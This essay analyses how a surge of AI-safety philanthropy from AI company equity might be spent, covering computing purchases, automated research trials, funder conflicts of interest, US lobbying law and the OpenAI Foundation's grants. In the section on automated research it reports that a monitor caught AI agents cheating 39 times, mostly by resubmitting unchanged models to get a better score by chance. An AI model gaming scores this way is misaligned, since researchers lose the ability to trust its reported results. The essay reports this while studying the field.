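The plan meets Patel's request for something concrete, with dates, budgets and interim tests. One test is whether transmission falls by more than 30% in real-world trials by the end of the third year. The plan would also guard against engineered pandemics, which Pannu expects AI to make easier to cause. But nearly all the money would go on trials, equipment and installation, so a donor who wanted to fund research into controlling AI systems would still need a different plan.

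An essay contest is weak evidence that no such plan exists. Patel ran it partly to find a research collaborator, entrants could instead answer one of three other questions, and 1,000 words leave little room for the details of an AI safety programme. One entrant who didn't win suggested giving a few exceptional people control of large budgets for decades to build new scientific fields. This is a serious proposal for spending money, but the donor would still have to find those people.

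Manifund also held a contest, with one category for systems to manage "the coming torrent of funding". It had planned to choose one winner in each of three categories, but liked the submissions so much that it chose 12, according to its *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*. People enjoy thinking about the problem, but spending the next five years running a solution takes much more commitment.

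Muehlhauser's list also suggests that good project ideas are less scarce than people to lead them. But 50 such projects, each using $10 million a year, would absorb only $500 million a year. That would be a large increase on today's spending, but a tenth of what donors would have to place at a 5% payout rate. To absorb the rest, the field would need far more projects of this kind or a few much more expensive ones.

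### The nonprofits that already exist

Ransohoff's call for new institutions drew objections from some people who run existing ones. *Silicon Valley Can't See Half the Social Sector* describes her plan as philanthropic start-ups run with the intensity of technology companies, and argues that it overlooks much of what nonprofits do. In *AI's new millionaires want to disrupt philanthropy*, Simkoff and Countryman-Quiroz (2026) argue that donors should visit existing organisations before deciding the sector needs rebuilding. They are a board director and the chief executive of JVS Bay Area, a job-training charity that would welcome support from such donors.

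Their main evidence is MacKenzie Scott's giving. She has given more than $26 billion to existing nonprofits since 2019, mostly in large, unrestricted gifts. They cite a three-year study by the Center for Effective Philanthropy in which 90% of recipients reported benefits such as stronger finances and expanded programmes. These results are self-reported, and a charity can grow stronger without achieving more per dollar. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary nonprofits collapse when they receive a lot of money.

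Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, partly agreed when he discussed Ransohoff's essay with the political theorist Rob Reich in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* in July 2026. He said that plenty of existing work could appeal to the new donors, and that nobody needed to rethink all of philanthropy from first principles. But he expected AI to be different, with historically large increases in the speed and scale of giving, and called this part of the problem "a huge can of worms".

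A donor interested in poverty can choose among thousands of established charities, and GiveDirectly can send more cash to more people. Donors who insist on AI safety have far fewer organisations to choose from, and most of these would have to change a great deal to spend ten times their current budgets. Charities in other fields can't easily fill the gap, since a job-training charity offered $10 million can't simply start testing AI models for dangerous capabilities.

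But the critics' argument does apply to the staff that AI safety organisations will find hardest to recruit. When the example organisation grows from 50 staff to 200, 48 of the 150 added posts are for managers, operations staff and recruiters. Someone who has run the finances of a large hospital charity, or a personnel director who has already taken an organisation through the same growth, could do one of those jobs without years of AI research. AI safety groups that recruit only from their own circles will miss these people.

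Donors could also pay large, established research institutions to open or expand AI safety teams. RAND, an American policy research organisation whose staff include MATS mentors, already has the finance, personnel and legal departments that a new nonprofit would spend its first years building. RAND would still have to find senior researchers to lead the teams, and its procedures might slow their work. These drawbacks may be acceptable to a donor who wants to place $50 million next year and can't find a founder.

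## Could computing power and other large purchases use the rest?

A donor who can't find enough organisations to fund can pay for large purchases instead, such as computing power. An organisation that wants to employ ten times as many researchers first has to find managers, recruiters and mentors, whereas a team that rents 1,000 AI chips this year can rent 10,000 next year with a bigger contract and a few more engineers. At the field's present spending of about $1.1 million per person, an extra $1 billion a year would require roughly 900 more staff, but it might require only about 50 if nearly all of it went on computing power.

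Safety researchers already use computing power to run experiments, such as training a model to deceive and checking whether a monitor detects it. They also pay for AI models to do some of the research. Ajeya Cotra, who led Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that more than 80% of the funder's grant money went to salaries. She thought that within a few years AI might do the work better than most of the people the funder supported, and that most of the money should then go to renting chips or paying for access to models.

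### What $1 billion of computing buys

Cloud companies rent out AI chips by the hour. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $1 billion buys 400 million chip-hours, enough to run about 46,000 chips nonstop for a year.

Actual prices depend on the chip and the kind of deal. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives mid-October transaction and median advertised prices for Nvidia's H100, an older chip still in heavy use. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks advertised prices for a mix of chips released since 2024.

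| Price used | Per chip-hour | Hours for $1 billion | Chips running for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round figure | $2.50 | 400 million | 46,000 |
| H100, transactions, October 2026 | $2.74 | 365 million | 42,000 |
| H100, advertised, October 2026 | $3.53 | 283 million | 32,000 |
| Newest chips, advertised, November 2026 | $5.45 | 183 million | 21,000 |

The newest chips generally do more work per hour, so the last row may not be the worst deal.

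Fifty engineers at $500,000 each would add only $25 million to a $1 billion bill. Donors who paid out 5% of a $100 billion pool could spend all $5 billion a year on about 208,000 H100s at the October transaction price. Computing can clearly use up the money, but these figures don't measure how much safety it would produce. An EA Forum post, *At what level of compute spending will AI Safety research be cut*, points out that even an experiment costing $5,000 or $10,000 starts to compete with saving a life through one of GiveWell's top charities. A donor spending $1 billion needs a much clearer idea of how the results might help than the vague one that would justify a $10 experiment.

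### Saving up for an intelligence explosion

The most ambitious case for buying computing power is in the informal post behind the 7% estimate. Its author would wait for the intelligence explosion and then buy huge amounts of computing power for AI systems doing safety research, experiments and training, and perhaps defences. If in charge of all AI safety philanthropy, the author would tentatively spend most of the money this way, because by the author's figures nonprofits need only about $7 billion in present value.

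The author compares uses of money in units, each as good as lowering the probability that AI systems seize control from humanity by one in a million. The next $1 million given to AI safety nonprofits achieves about 1.5 units, and $1 million set aside for computing achieves about 0.4. At these rates, $1 billion would be as good as cutting the risk of takeover by 0.15 percentage points if given to nonprofits, or by 0.04 points if set aside for computing.

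Nonprofits therefore achieve nearly four times as much per dollar at present. But the author thinks the computing figure could hold for tens of billions of dollars, whereas returns to nonprofits fall as they receive more. In an earlier note, the same author guessed that doubling yearly giving to AI safety nonprofits would roughly halve what the next dollar achieves. If every further doubling did the same, the nonprofit figure would drop from 1.5 to 0.4 once giving grew from $1.6 billion to $6 billion a year, and computing would be the better buy beyond that point. Total giving would slightly exceed $6 billion a year if new donors paid out 5% of a $100 billion pool.

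This result depends heavily on the 0.4, which the author calls very unstable. If the savings are invested better, the author's estimate rises to about 1, and donors should switch to computing once nonprofits receive just $2.4 billion a year. If the true figure is 0.1, donors shouldn't switch until nonprofits receive $24 billion a year, which is more than even a 20% payout would provide. The author adds that few people have studied the question, and that donors may not be able to turn money into computing power or use it well.

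The same list includes buying influence over what happens to distant galaxies, which might be possible if property rights survive an intelligence explosion. The author thinks this is probably impossible but still gives it 0.5 units per $1 million, slightly more than computing. That is a good reason not to take either figure too literally.

### Will the chips and models be for sale?

Chips have already been scarce. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes buyers rushing to get them in spring 2026, when demand jumped for Anthropic's models and for freely available ones. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, H100s for rent without a long contract were sold out from February to April. Contract prices rose from $1.45–1.95 an hour in October 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April 2026.

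Reports differ on how much rental prices have risen since January. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* put the increase at 35% for the H100 and 160% for the newer H200. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gave 54% and 143%, although both reports relied on the same data supplier by way of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. At either rate, a donor who had put off renting H200s for most of the year would have paid more than twice the January price.

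An intelligence explosion could push computing prices much higher, because an AI company that can use a chip to build a stronger model may outbid any charity for it. Cotra suggests that donors hedge by owning Nvidia shares, which should rise when chips become expensive, or by owning chips, which they could rent out until they needed them. If rental prices rose fivefold, a donor's cash would buy only a fifth as much computing as before, while shares that had also risen fivefold would still buy the same amount.

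Buying computing power early also risks overpaying if prices fall. SemiAnalysis's blended H100 price fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to about $2.80 in late 2025. A buyer who had locked in the earlier price for several years would have been paying more than double the later rate.

Chips are also of little use without good models to run on them. Cotra worries that a company far ahead of its rivals might sell only its weaker systems and keep the best for itself. She expects the market to be fairly open when AI begins to automate much of AI research, with the leading companies within about a month of each other. She is very uncertain about what happens later. A donor who owned chips would still need a company's permission to run its latest model on them. Donors who founded or work at an AI company may be better able than most to arrange this access in advance.

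They would need to do so early because the window for using it may be short. Cotra thinks the approach needs at least six months or a year between AI becoming very useful for safety research and AI becoming uncontrollable. During that time funders would have to notice what was happening, choose projects and move billions of dollars. Cotra doubts that Coefficient Giving's usual process, in which fairly junior staff propose grants, would suit a $1 billion decision about one line of automated research. Some work would also be slow however much computing power it had, because AI systems working in parallel may still need one insight before they can reach the next.

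### Would AI companies do it anyway?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI systems in their own safety work. Cotra's main fear is that they won't devote enough AI labour to it. A company with AI labour equivalent to 100,000 very capable people might assign the equivalent of only 100 to safety, because its competitors would be racing to build stronger models.

If she is right, a donor who paid for another 1,000 would increase the effort elevenfold. If the company had already assigned 20,000, the same purchase would add only 5%. Nvidia's commitment to UK researchers shows that companies will sometimes provide computing for outsiders too, though it is small compared with the sums considered here.

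Donors would also be paying the companies whose products worry them. If they spent $1 billion on access to Claude, Anthropic would receive $1 billion in revenue, some of which it could use to build more capable models. The net benefit of buying AI labour from a leading company is therefore smaller than the value of the research. The difference might be large if the company is short of money and very small if investors would have provided the same money anyway. Researchers can avoid this problem by renting chips and running freely available models, but they would be limited to what those models can do.

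### What AI researchers can do so far

Two experiments from summer 2026 tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on different kinds of research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked it to fix ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Two of the three authors have positions at Anthropic, which sells the model.

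For each fault, four AI agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method and explained it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. A separate program scored the trained model on questions the agents had never seen, and the agents read one another's results before trying again.

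The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that rises from 60% to 80% on a test has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined several tests using a geometric mean, which multiplies the results before taking a root. A method that left one test unimproved therefore scored zero overall, so an agent couldn't succeed by training for a single test.

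On all ten faults, the agents' best method beat the original model on a test they had not been optimising for. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on a method. Their ideas covered seven faults, and the agents found a better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because each human idea got one attempt while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Still, starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

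A second trial came closer to the plan of using AI to make its successors safe. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. The audit covered only the faults that Sonnet 5 had worked on, so it doesn't show that the two models were almost equally safe overall.

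Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, or about $1,600 if each also kept an H100 chip busy at the October price. Runs this cheap would not easily absorb billions of dollars. At the higher price, $1 billion would pay for about 600,000 runs, and researchers would first have to find that many problems worth working on and build reliable tests for them.

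People would also have to check the results. The agents produced 1,601 methods, so reading the papers at one an hour would take a full-time employee a year. Researchers can't rely on the scores alone, because a monitor confirmed 39 cases of cheating, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating.

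In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that is harder to score. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to tell when tabular data has changed too much for a model to handle reliably. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model access and a separate budget for chips. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

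The human reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had handled the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines, but they made poor research decisions. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers had already pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human reviewers criticised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Neither agent spent half of its $3,000, so more money for model access would have made little difference.

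A repeat of one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better. But since Opus 4.8 did so well on the ten faults, the difference is probably due to the task. The agents in the first experiment had a score to improve, while those in the second had to decide what would count as a good answer.

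For now, computing power is most useful where somebody has built a test that is hard to cheat on. Money can buy many attempts at passing the test, but designing it still takes skilled people. Some future tests will be much more expensive to run. Chen and colleagues expect that some faults will appear only when an AI system works for days at a time, so researchers may need many long runs to study them. These could use far more computing power than half-hour training runs on one chip, and they are a more convincing use for billions of dollars than hundreds of thousands of cheap runs.

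### Pandemic defences, security and verification

Physical projects can use large sums without waiting for better AI. Jassi Pannu's prize-winning plan to stop airborne disease would cost $4–6 billion a year for ten years, about as much as donors would spend by paying out 5% of a $100 billion pool each year. Cotra also recommends stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines early, because stockpiles take a long time to set up and AI may not help much with manufacturing when the danger arrives.

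Buying lamps and masks isn't AI safety work as defined here, even if AI makes engineered pathogens more likely. A donor who wants to prevent severe harm from AI may still reasonably pay for them. Research on increasing human intelligence also falls outside the definition. A reply to the earlier note on AI labour suggested that such research could easily use $100 million.

Governments have strong reasons to pay for pandemic defences. Donors would probably make the most difference in the early stages of Pannu's plan, the trials and first lamp purchases, because good results and a working industry could lead governments to spend sooner. Donations for the installation stage are more likely to replace money that governments would have spent anyway. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme might also fund some of this work.

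Security for model weights is closer to AI safety. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Research on preventing such theft counts as AI safety work, but guards, locks and secure data centres are mostly a business expense. A company worth $1.5 trillion can afford them, but it may spend too little because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. Donors could pay for work that helps the whole industry, such as published designs for secure hardware and independent attempts to break in, without covering each company's security bill.

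Verification technology also counts, because it is meant to make agreements limiting dangerous AI development enforceable. Its cost is hard to estimate before anyone knows what an agreement would require. Suppose donors spend $200 million developing a device that records how AI chips are used, and governments then require it on ten million chips at $200 each. Installation would cost $2 billion, but chip owners or governments would pay for it. Governments have less reason to fund the development before they have an agreement to enforce, so donors could matter a great deal at that stage. Donors may not have to fund all of the development, because Anthropic says its institute will work on systems for checking whether AI developers have slowed down or stopped.

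## Which organisations cannot or will not take the money?

Scott Alexander named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well. Two of them, METR and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, don't accept donations from people who work at leading AI companies, so other donors would have to supply $20 million of the $50 million. METR assesses the risks of those companies' models and Tarbell funds reporting on them, so readers would have good reason to trust either organisation less if Anthropic's shareholders paid its salaries.

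### Who refuses whose money

METR's rule has become stricter as the money has come closer. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in an earlier fundraising post that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. In March 2026, METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions", and that in practice it was usually stricter still. It now accepts no donation made by, or at the direction of, any employee of a frontier AI company, according to METR's *Why donate?*

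The words "at the direction of" matter because an engineer who has put her shares into a donor-advised fund still recommends where the money goes. In a pooled fund, the managers choose the grants. METR lists Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds among its supporters, so her money could apparently still reach METR if she gave it to Longview without naming a recipient. The rule also doesn't mention investors, and METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a supporter, whose backer, Jaan Tallinn, invested early in Anthropic. The field is so small that an evaluator might have trouble paying its staff if it refused all money with any connection to an AI company.

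METR also depends on the companies for free access to their models, which Barnes listed as a conflicting incentive. A company that disliked a report could in principle take that access away. Personal ties are even harder to avoid. Ajeya Cotra now works at METR after leading technical AI safety grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic.

Tarbell refuses corporate contributions from companies that develop frontier AI, and in March 2026 it said it did "not currently" accept personal donations from their employees either. It publishes Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Under Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, funders don't choose or review stories, and reporters disclose the relationship when they write about a funder.

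Epoch AI does accept money from AI companies. Most of its income comes from grants and donations, but it also has funding and contracts from companies such as Google, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*. It also built a mathematics benchmark with OpenAI. These ties seem less serious than they would be at METR, because Epoch AI mainly measures how fast AI is progressing and doesn't certify that anyone's model is safe. It is still awkward when a company advertises its score on a benchmark that a competitor helped create.

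In March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had no published policy on gifts from AI company employees. FAR.AI, which does technical safety research, relies at least partly on disclosure, and promises in *We are committed to transparency* to name its funders in its papers. It sometimes signs agreements that stop it from discussing tests of unreleased models, but says it will never sign one that limits what it can say about publicly available models.

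It is much easier for an organisation to write a rule about which gifts to refuse before anyone has offered it $20 million. An organisation without a published policy may still refuse some gifts, but its managers will have to decide which ones while a donor waits for an answer, perhaps with several salaries depending on it.

### Reviewers without a stake in Anthropic

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing severe risks from its models, Anthropic has said that it needs outsiders of this kind. Since February 2026, the policy has committed Anthropic to publishing regular Risk Reports and working towards having outside organisations review them in public.

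Anthropic bars these reviewers from having a financial interest in the company. This rule covers the organisation, the people doing the review and anyone above them in the organisation. None of these people may be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone at Anthropic. Anthropic also says that reviewers should not depend entirely on it and similar companies for their revenue and success.

These conditions don't mention employees' donations. A nonprofit that receives Anthropic shares and keeps them clearly has a financial interest, while one that receives cash does not, at least in the narrow sense. But suppose a reviewer has an annual budget of $20 million, $12 million of which comes from Anthropic employees who sell shares to make their gifts. If a damning report halved the share price and the donors halved their gifts, the reviewer would lose $6 million, or 30% of its budget, and its staff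 would know this while writing the report.

Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, wrote on LessWrong that many Anthropic employees are socially part of the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might become reviewers, Transformer reported. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Fortune (2025) noted when he joined that three close family members then held influential roles at the company. The ban on family ties would disqualify him as an outside reviewer, but a reviewer could apparently accept a large cash gift from his household.

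Anthropic has seldom had to find an outside reviewer so far, because its Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge the risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the first condition a very high bar, since the model must be able to double the pace of AI progress. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes outside review as potentially very valuable but "quite experimental".

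METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports but accepts no payment for this work. METR's *Featured Research* lists three such reviews between October 2025 and May 2026. The $15 million that METR said it could use in 2026 is less than 1% of what the field expected to receive that year. Ten organisations of METR's size would need $150 million, which donors without AI company shares could probably provide.

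An evaluator that refuses the new money could end up worse off than if the money had never arrived, because salaries elsewhere could rise. Barnes says METR has to compete with AI companies for researchers and that fundraising limits its hiring to some degree. If Anthropic employees fund higher salaries at other safety nonprofits, METR will have to match those too, using money from a smaller group of donors.

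### What the law allows

US tax law makes other work hard to fund because it treats lobbying and elections differently from research. Lobbying here means trying to influence legislation, and mostly excludes policy research and advice to regulators.

| Payer or recipient | Lobbying | Elections | Tax deduction for the donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Penalty tax if it lobbies or earmarks grants for lobbying | Not allowed | Yes |
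| 501(c)(3) public charity | Allowed within limits | Not allowed | Yes |
| Donor-advised fund | Much the same limits as its host charity | Not allowed | Yes |
| 501(c)(4) group | No limit | Allowed if it isn't the main activity | No |
| Individual | No limit | Allowed, with caps on gifts to candidates | No |
| Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic forbids it | Anthropic forbids it | Not relevant |

The lobbying limit for public charities tightens as a share of their spending as they grow. Many opt into a test that lets them spend on lobbying 20% of their first $500,000, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million a year. A charity that spends $5 million may spend $400,000 of it on lobbying. It reaches the $1 million ceiling when its budget is $17 million, and the ceiling stays the same if new donors raise that budget to $170 million. A charity that doesn't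 opt in faces a vaguer rule that lobbying may not be a substantial part of its work.

A private foundation can give general support to a charity that lobbies within these limits. It can also pay a 501(c)(4) group for a charitable project, such as a research report, but it must supervise how the group spends the money. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so most of the money that Coefficient Giving directs comes with these restrictions.

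An individual donor can give directly to a 501(c)(4) lobbying group, but she can't deduct the gift. If a deduction saves her 40% of a gift in tax, giving $1 million to a charity costs her $600,000, while the same $600,000 gives the lobbying group only $600,000. The group therefore has to do about 1.7 times as much good per dollar to match the charity. A donor who has already moved her shares into a donor-advised fund can't easily use them for such a gift.

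An LLC can normally pay for lobbying, but Anthropic has barred the Public Benefit Fund from doing so, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*. The governance rules that Anthropic has promised will presumably determine whether the fund may support a charity that lobbies a little.

The fund, the employees' pledges and the equity match are worth about $137 billion at the IPO price, or 55% of the charitable Anthropic equity. Very little of this can pay for lobbying. The founders' $113 billion is more flexible, at least until they move it into foundations or donor-advised funds, and employees can also fund lobbying with shares they haven't pledged.

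Anthropic itself is paying for advocacy with company money. It gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards, on the condition that the money not be used to influence elections (Anthropic, 2026). Transformer describes the group as backing candidates who support AI safety regulation. Even a restricted gift can help the group back candidates, because it lets the group spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

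### Will these donors pay for a pause?

The law leaves donors plenty of room to support strict regulation or a halt to the development of more powerful AI, but critics doubt that they will. Transformer quotes an EA Forum commenter who predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and would favour charities that suit their interests. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group campaigning for a halt, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She is a disappointed applicant, and Coefficient Giving may simply think little of her group's plans, but the suspicion will be harder to dismiss when the money comes from Anthropic's staff.

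Such a bias can appear without anyone at Anthropic ordering it. Its employees work with people who think building advanced AI carefully is better than leaving it to others, and people who strongly disagree are unlikely to apply to work there. Many employees also share friends and advisers. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence team combined.

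Generous pledges may even strengthen the bias. Consider an employee with $10 million of shares who has promised to give away 80%. A law that halved the share price would cost her $1 million and her charities $4 million. She could oppose the law unselfishly, because the $4 million would have funded research. Selling her shares early would largely remove this reason, though she would still have a job at the company and colleagues who might resent her gift.

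Karnofsky's strategy shows how a sincere view can lead donors away from funding a pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that no leading company will slow down much on its own, and that governments find it easier to require safety measures that companies already take. He therefore wants companies to adopt more measures that reduce risk without slowing them down. Critics call this motivated reasoning, but he also thinks regulators would be right to conclude that they can't leave safety to the companies, and he doesn't rule out an industry-wide pause. A donor who agrees with him would probably fund evaluations and technical research well before street protests.

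Anthropic money already seems to be paying for more than technical research, contrary to the simplest form of the charge against it. According to Transformer, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 by March 2026 to campaigns supporting four politicians, including Scott Wiener and Alex Bores. Anthropic also wants a law, covering its own models, that would let governments fine AI companies and slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

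But Anthropic helped to design these rules, which concern the release of dangerous models more than a general halt to building them. Transformer expects little of the new money to reach PauseAI, MIRI or Evitable, groups whose views fit badly with Anthropic's business. It expects the same for groups at the other extreme that want less regulation, such as the Abundance Institute. That seems a reasonable guess about most donors, but some of Anthropic's several thousand employees and seven founders will probably disagree with the majority, and a campaign group doesn't need many large donors.

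Outsiders will be able to check the guess once the gifts begin. If groups that call for binding limits on AI development grow much more slowly than the rest of the field, critics will have a stronger case, though not a conclusive one. Those groups may also be slower to build organisations that can use the money, or they may refuse it. A group that calls Anthropic reckless, for example, would have to explain why Anthropic's founders were its main supporters.

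### Gaps that Coefficient Giving leaves

The field's dependence on Coefficient Giving has produced similar gaps. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours wrote in early 2025 that many organisations received about 80% of their budget from it. He also noted that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could have feelings, and organisations associated with the rationalist community, including MIRI. Good Ventures had also pulled back from many think tanks outside the US, which worried about seeming to be influenced by an American funder.

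Good Ventures may have been right about each of these, but when it is wrong, hardly anyone else has the money to correct its mistakes. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that many of its staff have close personal ties to organizations that benefit from its grants, and it has a conflict-of-interest policy. In October 2025 it published a post calling for more AI safety funders to "correct our blind spots and make new bets".

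Coefficient Giving estimates that the AI safety gifts it recommends to outside donors are typically 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grant, the least promising one it would still make. By that estimate, a donor who gives $1 million to one of these recommendations would do as much good as Good Ventures would by adding $2–5 million to its own AI safety grants. This is largely because outside donors can support work that Good Ventures can't or won't fund.

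The estimate doesn't show that independent donors choose better, because it compares a few selected gifts with the bottom of Good Ventures' list, and Coefficient Giving made both judgements itself. The advantage should also shrink as money arrives. If Anthropic's employees all follow Coefficient Giving's recommendations, the field will have many more donors but not many more people deciding what to fund. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund is only a partial alternative, because it looks for projects that a wide range of donors can easily understand, which tends to exclude politically sensitive work.

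Existing funders can fill some of the gaps by moving their money. Suppose Coefficient Giving pays a technical research group $20 million a year. If Anthropic employees took over that funding, Coefficient Giving could give the $20 million to evaluators and journalists who refuse employees' gifts. Each kind of work would then receive as much as if the employees had funded the evaluators and journalists directly. This works well for METR and Tarbell. It helps much less with lobbying, because the legal limits also apply to Good Ventures' money, and it doesn't help groups that Good Ventures has already decided not to support.

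### Where money could stay scarce

Technical research and training programmes are the most likely to have more money than they can use well. Gifts to them are tax-deductible, the work suits donors who understand it, and no law or company rule prevents the donations. Foundations, donor-advised funds and the Public Benefit Fund can all support them, so the weakest technical projects may get funding while much better advocacy projects still need it.

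Independent evaluators and journalists face a milder shortage of acceptable funding because they need modest sums, which several existing funders can provide. The shortage is more likely to become a problem if governments or companies begin to require many more outside reviews, or if salaries elsewhere in the field rise quickly. Governments could then become important customers, and METR already has a small contract with the European AI Office. Think tanks outside the US may find Anthropic's money no more acceptable than Good Ventures', since it is also American and comes from a company they want their governments to regulate.

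Lobbying for strict limits on AI, and especially campaigning for a pause, could stay short of money the longest. Most institutional funders can't pay for much lobbying, and the individuals who can are mostly shareholders in the companies those limits would restrain. But the sums involved are small enough that one donor could end the shortage. One per cent of a single founder's pledge is about $160 million at the IPO price, four times what Anthropic has given Public First Action.

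## What has the OpenAI Foundation's spending shown so far?

The OpenAI Foundation's record is the best evidence so far of what happens when AI company equity turns into charitable spending. The Foundation has owned its stake since October 2025 and has begun making large grants, while most holders of Anthropic shares can't yet sell or give away more than a fraction of them.

The nonprofit had been giving away little. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI set up its for-profit business, and that it granted $7.6 million in 2024. About a quarter of the 2024 grants went to AI safety work. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists $1 million for an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 to the University of California,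 Berkeley, for research on "superalignment", OpenAI's term for controlling AI systems far more capable than people.

In 2025 the Foundation awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, according to a *New York Times* report on its tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of it went to local community groups. In October 2025 the Foundation also committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", with no end date. That December, the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that the Foundation hadn't said how quickly it would grant the money.

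The OpenAI Foundation first indicated its spending plans on 24 March 2026, when Taylor (2026) wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programmes. The spending on community programmes doesn't count towards the $25 billion.

### Approved and paid

By early December, the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report that also draws on the *New York Times* article. The tax filing covers only 2025, so these figures presumably come from the Foundation itself.

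The Foundation therefore reached $1 billion in approvals more than three months before Taylor's year ended. If "invest" meant paying the money out, the Foundation was still short of $1 billion.

The Foundation began 2025 with only about $14 million on hand, so it must have since sold shares or received cash from elsewhere, perhaps from OpenAI, to pay its large grants. The lack of a public market for OpenAI's shares evidently didn't prevent those grants.

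The Foundation is still spending slowly relative to its wealth. Its assets were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, so $1 billion is 0.6% of them, or 0.9% at an annual rate. That is below the 1.2% a year that the very rich typically give. The Foundation isn't legally a private foundation, so it doesn't have to follow the US rule that private foundations distribute about 5% of their assets a year, which for it would be more than $8 billion.

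If the Foundation spent $1.5 billion a year and every dollar counted towards the commitment, it would need about 17 years to spend the $25 billion. That would be far too slow for someone who expects transformative AI within a few years. But a new programme's first year is a poor guide to its later pace, and approvals in 2026 were already about 24 times the previous year's grants.

### The announced grants

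The table separates what the Foundation and OpenAI have promised from the services OpenAI is offering and the money the Foundation has paid.

| Date | Payer and purpose | Grants or budget announced | Credits or services | Cash paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Foundation, all grants | Not stated | None stated | $7.6 million |
| December 2025 | Foundation, 208 community groups | $40.5 million | None stated | Not stated |
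| February 2026 | OpenAI, The Alignment Project | $7.5 million | None stated | Not stated |
| Spring 2026 | Foundation, second wave of community grants | $9.5 million | None stated | Not stated |
| April 2026 | Foundation, Alzheimer's research | Over $100 million | None stated | Not stated |
| About May 2026 | Foundation, workers and the economy | $250 million | None stated | Not stated |
| About June 2026 | Foundation, AI resilience | Over $130 million | None stated | Not stated |
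| September 2026 | OpenAI, cyberdefence | See next column | $1 billion, including tools, training and technical aid | Not stated |
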